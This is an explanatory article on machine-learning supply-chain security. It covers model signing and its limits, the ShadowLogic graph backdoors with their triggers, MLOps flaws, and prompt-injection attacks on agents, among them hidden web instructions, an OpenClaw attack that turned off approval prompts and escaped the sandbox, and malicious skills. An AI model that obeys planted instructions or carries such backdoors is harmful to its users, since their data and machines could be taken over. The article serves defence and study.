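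The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the old signature would no longer match the manifest. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, but that would fool only a user who had not specified whose signature to expect. They could also delete the signature, which would fool anyone who accepts unsigned models.

Long-lived private keys are hard to protect, so the project recommends Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to the signer's login or to the computer job that trained the model. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signature.

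CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also advises users to verify the model after downloading it and again immediately before loading it.

This kind of signature proves less about provenance than Wickens hoped for in 2024. It shows who signed the files, but not what data or process produced them. CoSAI wants makers to sign statements about the data and process too, and about properties such as test scores, but the 2025 specification leaves most of this for later. A signed statement can still be false, since the signature proves only who made the statement. CoSAI says users should stop trusting a signer they catch lying.

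### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, which is later than CoSAI prefers. Users verify the models with NVIDIA's public certificate, even when another company trained the original. For example, the catalogue's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 carries a "Signed" badge. The badge confirms that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match what Meta produced.

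Progress at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) says that the partners "integrated" the standard into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment with a prototype. Pearcy also called it prototyping that month. Employees of Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the specification, but that doesn't mean those companies sign their models. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026), a podcast episode with the project's lead, invited volunteers to help with "signature format convergence", so the industry had evidently not yet settled on a single format.

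### What each check would catch

Signing is most useful when someone tampers with a benign model after its maker has signed it. Verification then fails no matter what the attacker changed, even if a scanner would pass the altered weights. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only if users insist on the maker's signature and the hub cannot sign for the maker. CoSAI omits these conditions when it concludes that signing eliminates the risk completely, which makes its claim too strong. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub confirmed the uploader's identity and signed the model automatically during upload. Someone who took over such a hub might be able to sign an altered model in the uploader's name.

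Converting a model to another format changes its files, so the original signature no longer applies and whoever converts the model has to sign the result. In the attack Wickens and Schulz described on Hugging Face's conversion service, a signature from the conversion bot would not have helped, because the attacker would have been acting as the bot.

Signing offers little protection against a malicious model signed by its own maker. Verification succeeds because the signature is genuine and the files are unchanged. Only a scan could reveal the malicious code, and scans have the error rates given above. The signature does tie the model to an identity that others can then avoid, but an attacker with a throwaway account loses little if they do. Signing would help more against impersonation. The fake OpenAI repository that spread malware in 2026 could not have carried OpenAI's signature, but only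 people who checked for a signature would have been protected.

If an attacker steals a signing identity, verification still succeeds and points to someone the user trusts. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates, so there is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can request a new certificate. The public log would then show a signature that the real owner never made, but someone has to be watching the log to notice, and by then users may have loaded the model.

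An attacker may not need to steal an identity. Pearcy cites the SolarWinds attack, in which altered software went undetected for months, partly because it had a valid signature. The intruders had changed the software before SolarWinds signed it. Google (2025) acknowledges the same limit for models, saying that signing protects users "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy".

### Backdoors without malicious code

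The hardest case for both checks is a backdoor in a file that contains no malicious code. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) showed how to create one by changing a model's computational graph, the part of some model files that lists the calculations and their order. They added a branch that looks for a trigger in the input and replaces the model's answer when it finds one. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model or obtain its training data.

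The researchers demonstrated the method on three models. An image classifier labelled eleven ordinary pictures correctly, then labelled all eleven as a tench, a kind of fish, once the researchers added a red square. An object detector stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. A small language model responded to a trigger phrase with a sentence the researchers had chosen. The demonstrations show that the method works, though the team published no large-scale tests.

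A scanner that searches for dangerous Python functions would find nothing in such a file, because the backdoor consists of ordinary mathematical operations. The backdoor also remains when someone adapts the model. In *Persistent Backdoors*, another HiddenLayer study, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) put one into a model that detects people in images. It worked on every image containing the trigger, before and after further training on clean data, and it survived conversion to two other formats.

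For comparison, they trained a conventional backdoor into the weights of the same model. It worked on 74 per cent of triggered images at first, and on 36 per cent after a short period of further training on clean data. The original model, which had no backdoor, also gave the attacker's answer on 36 per cent of them. So in this one small test, the further training removed the backdoor almost entirely.

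In 2024, Wickens and his co-authors warned of "undetectable backdoors". Ten months later, Ring and Divyanshu wrote that HiddenLayer's scanner could detect the ShadowLogic kind. Both statements come from HiddenLayer, which sells the scanner. They can be reconciled because software that examines the graph can find the added branch, even if older scanners did not examine the graph. Ring and Divyanshu show one successful detection and give no error rates, so it is unclear how well the scanner distinguishes a backdoor from an unusual but legitimate design.

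A backdoor trained into the weights adds no such branch. Wickens and his co-authors cite academic arguments that some of these backdoors may be impossible to detect. Kellas and colleagues deliberately left tampered weights out of PickleBall's scope.

Signing can expose either kind of backdoor if the attacker adds it after the maker signs the model. If the backdoor was already in the model, the signature will still be valid. A provenance record might help once someone discovers the backdoor, because investigators could trace it to the data or training step responsible and look for other models that share that source. This depends on the maker having recorded those steps honestly.

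## How machine learning security fits into ordinary security work

Scanning and signing each let some malicious models through, so a company also has to limit the damage a malicious model can do. Most ways to do that, such as requiring a login on every server and giving each account few permissions, are older than machine learning. On the mnemonic security podcast in 2024, Wickens said that part of protecting AI was "traditional security" of this kind, which nobody could ignore. But he considered language models "completely new" and said they required a "hybrid security posture".

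He called that "a whole other question" and did not define it. His remarks on prompt injection suggest where the new part begins. A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. Developers can fix a server that lacks a login by adding one, but prompt injection has no such fix because, in Wickens's view, there are as many ways to write an injection as there are to write a sentence. He recommended making the model more resistant and then filtering its inputs and outputs, but he still expected a "cat and mouse game".

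### Old flaws in new tools

Wickens's main example of neglected traditional security was MLOps tools, the software data scientists use to build, track, store and deploy models. He described them as "full of holes" and said their flaws reminded him of software from 20 years ago. Some tools had no authentication, and some would run any code a user sent. By contrast, he said, an attacker could probably have broken into an iPhone fairly easily ten or fifteen years earlier, but by 2024 needed a long chain of separate flaws.

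He attributed this partly to the tools' academic origins and partly to how quickly companies adopted them. Security specialists had not yet paid the tools much attention, so they were "once again playing catch up". In *Rage against the machine (learning)*, a talk for the LABScon security conference, Wickens likewise promised problems that "will sound a little too familiar".

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024), an article with no named author, describes six flaws in ClearML, a platform where teams track experiments and share models. One was that the file server, which stores the models by default, did not check who was making a request, so anyone who could reach it could upload, replace or delete anyone's files. ClearML's web page still showed a changed file's old size and fingerprint, so a colleague who looked there would have seen nothing wrong. If the altered file was a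 pickle, loading it would have run the attacker's code. Verifying a signature would have exposed the change.

To replace a particular file, an attacker had to know its address on the server, which included a long identifier that outsiders could not see. HiddenLayer's researchers got around this with another of the six flaws, cross-site request forgery. In this old kind of web attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is already logged in. The researchers' page made the browser invite them into the victim's workspace, where they could see the identifiers.

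The researchers also searched for ClearML servers exposed to the internet and got 179 results. Of the servers they could reach, 19 per cent, or about 34 at most, had no login on the web page. ClearML's documentation had warned that a secure installation took extra steps, much as Python's manual had warned about pickle. ClearML's developers worked with HiddenLayer to resolve the six flaws within 90 days.

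Like HiddenLayer, JFrog found such problems, and its *From MLOps to MLOops* reports more than 20 vulnerabilities in open-source machine learning platforms. One that JFrog found in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit, let users with limited permissions access restricted files and gain more permissions, according to SiliconANGLE's *JFrog report highlights critical security flaws in machine learning platforms* (2024).

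These counts do not show that MLOps tools have more flaws than other software of the same age, and both companies sell protection. The type of flaw is better evidence for Wickens's comparison. A file server that requires no login can be secured with a precaution that was already routine elsewhere, without a new theory of AI security.

### Data scientists as privileged users

Wickens proposes treating data scientists as highly privileged users because weak tools matter more when the people using them have broad access. On the podcast, he imagined a company that stores personal data in the cloud and processes it with an MLOps tool that accepts tasks from anybody. He said "somebody like me" could then install a backdoor on the system and copy the data without taking over an administrator's account. HiddenLayer's ClearML article adds that an intruder could tamper with training data or use the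 company's expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency.

Wickens proposed protecting these accounts, not giving them more access. He did not list the controls he wanted, but companies usually require stronger logins for privileged accounts, record what they do, and limit each one to what its owner needs. Such limits are hard to apply to data scientists, because training a model can require a lot of data at once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in a guide to AI supply chains, notes that organisations often keep training data in one place to retrieve it efficiently. Even a carefully limited account may therefore expose most of it.

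The podcast's host, Robby Peralta, said that software engineers had 30 years to learn about security and that data scientists had better learn much faster. Wickens answered that security was "all of our responsibility" and that nobody needed to "put the onus entirely on the data scientist". His precedent was software, where engineers gradually learned to write safer code while companies employed other people to review it and investigate attacks. He expected data scientists and security teams to move closer together in the same way.

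Wickens also said that HiddenLayer aimed to take the security load off data science teams, so this view suits its business. The advice is still sensible, because a security team can put a login on a server without understanding the models stored there. When teams share the work, someone has to decide who does what. HiddenLayer (2026) reported that 73 per cent of the organisations in its latest survey had internal conflict over who owned AI security controls.

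### Agents and their skills

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. When Peralta asked about agents in 2024, Wickens said that the more access they had, the more there was to attack. In his example, an agent with access to a company's customer records visits a web page, reads a prompt injection there, copies the records to a public service and emails them out. He conceded that such an attack depended on "a lot of ifs and buts", but thought that it would happen.

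The first step had already happened in a milder form. Wickens credited the researcher Kai Greshake with showing that Microsoft's Bing assistant would follow instructions hidden in a web page, for example in white text on a white background. The assistant began suggesting spam links and talking like a pirate. Wickens also described a Black Hat Europe talk that raised the possibility of hiding instructions in a Wikipedia image, which could affect every model that processed it.

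By 2026, people were running agents far more powerful than the Bing assistant. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can run commands on its user's computer. MITRE (2026), the American nonprofit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, reported that HiddenLayer researchers had built a web page whose hidden instructions abused OpenClaw's control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input. Wickens's chain starts in a similar way, with a web page taking over the agent.

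MITRE also described an attack that began when a user clicked a link. It used cross-site request forgery, an old web weakness also found in ClearML, to change the agent's settings. The attacker could then turn off the requests for the user's approval, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. Because of the agent's permissions, a traditional web attack was enough to take control of the whole machine. This supports the hybrid approach, because a defender would need to know both web security and language models to understand the full attack.

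In a later Help Net Security video, *Securing agentic AI systems before they go rogue*, Wickens named prompt injection and excessive privileges as the main weaknesses of AI agents. He recommended monitoring agents, logging their actions and limiting what they can access.

HiddenLayer has since extended the supply chain argument to agent "skills", in work that does not list Wickens as an author. Janus and Simpson (2026), in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk*, explain that a skill is a package of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts attached. The agent reads the instructions when it needs them. People share skills much as they share models, and ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill site, had more than 70,000 by June 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish one, and skills carry no cryptographic signature.

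Criminals have already published skills with instructions for agents to download malware. Other skills are harder to classify. Janus and Simpson mention one that made an agent slip an affiliate link, which earns its owner a commission, into every recommendation. A malware scanner has little to detect in such a skill because the harmful instruction is an ordinary English sentence. A sandbox may not help either, since the user asked the agent to recommend products. Janus and Simpson want sites to review skills before publishing them, and want agents to accept only skills signed by a trusted publisher.

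Evidence from outside HiddenLayer supports the basic claim. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks's security research group, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026. ClawHub had added malware scanning after earlier attacks, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. Five is few compared with 70,000, but these are only the ones that one group found. HiddenLayer has a growing stake in the subject because, according to Arghire, it plans to spend its latest funding on protecting coding agents.

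### How many companies have had a breach

To show how far the problem had spread, Wickens cited a survey by his employer, HiddenLayer (2024), of 150 leaders in IT security and data science. Their companies had an average of 1,689 models in use, which Wickens rounded to 1,700, and 77 per cent said they had identified a breach of their AI in the past year.

Peralta doubted the last figure. He asked whether the respondents were HiddenLayer's clients, which would have explained it, and how so many companies could detect such a breach. Wickens didn't say whether they were clients. He suggested that a company might notice someone trying to subvert a model or reach its data, but said he was "not 100% sure on the visibility" companies had, though he was sure they were "keeping close tabs on it".

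The sample size is not the main difficulty. If the 150 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{150}} \approx 0.07$$

or about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority. But HiddenLayer's announcement does not explain how it chose the respondents or what counted as a breach. Only 14 per cent of the IT leaders said that their companies were planning and testing for attacks on AI models, which makes widespread detection harder to believe. The average number of models also reveals little about a typical company, because a few very large ones could account for most of the total.

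HiddenLayer has published two more editions of the report. It announced the second in March 2025 but evidently misdated the announcement by a year (HiddenLayer, 2024). Wickens discussed the report the following month on The Cybersecurity Defenders Podcast, in the episode *The AI Threat Landscape Report with Eoin Wickens* (2025).

| Edition | People surveyed | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 77% had identified a breach in the past year |
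| 2025 | 250 | 74% definitely had a breach in 2024, "up from 67%" |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% did not know whether they had had one |

The 67 per cent in the second edition does not match the 77 per cent in the first. Perhaps the higher figure included people who only suspected a breach, but HiddenLayer does not explain the difference. The 2026 result supports Peralta's doubt. If 31 per cent did not know, at most 69 per cent could have reported a breach, below the previous year's 74 per cent. The sample size is also uncertain, since HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to "500+ security professionals" while the press release gives 250.

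Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident* (2024) reported that a third of the security and IT professionals surveyed by HackerOne, another security company, had seen an AI-related incident in the past year. The gap between this figure and 77 per cent suggests that the results depend heavily on whom a company asks and how it words the question. Neither survey can show how common attacks through downloaded models are.

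### Wickens's advice and the public frameworks

When Peralta asked where companies could turn for help, Wickens said MITRE ATLAS was "great at helping to define the space". He also named a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST and security frameworks from Google, IBM and Databricks. He did not mention OWASP, the nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, and no public statement by him about its lists has turned up. But Janus and Simpson recommend two of its lists for agents.

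ATLAS, OWASP and government agencies now cover most of what Wickens advised. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications on language models, so a small image classifier in a pickle file falls largely outside its scope. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on AI supply chains in general, and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, co-signed its guide.

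| Wickens's advice | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's 2026 list | Australian guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust downloaded models | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Supply chain, ranked fourth | Use formats that hold no executable code |
| Sign models and verify them | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Supply chain | Check hashes and signatures |
| Secure MLOps tools | Lateral Movement | No separate category | Scan, update and limit permissions |
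| Protect data scientists' accounts | Lateral Movement | No separate category | Consider who can reach data and models |
| Limit what agents can access | AI Agent Tool | Excessive agency, ranked third | Give software minimum permissions |

MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers attackers who get in through a system's hardware, data, software or model. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) uses "lateral movement" for the stage when an intruder spreads from one system to others. It lists model registries and experiment trackers as likely targets, and notes that agents often have more permissions than ordinary users. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* covers malicious tools that people connect to their agents.

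OWASP (2026) published its current list in August. Prompt injection remains first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that supply chain risks fell from third to fourth, while excessive agency, the danger of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. The ranking only compares risks with one another, so the fall does not mean that supply chains have become safer. The change fits the shift in Wickens's warnings from model files towards agents.

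The Australian guide is the closest match to Wickens's views. It says that existing security considerations for new software "still apply" to AI, and it advises readers to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted". It also recommends model scanners, but warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify and that users should assess them before relying on them. This warning also applies to HiddenLayer's products.

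MITRE's ATLAS also describes an attack that a single check at download would miss. In an *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. People tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it, and the publisher's signature on the update would still be valid. The Australian guide recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions an organisation has approved and testing each new version before anyone uses it.
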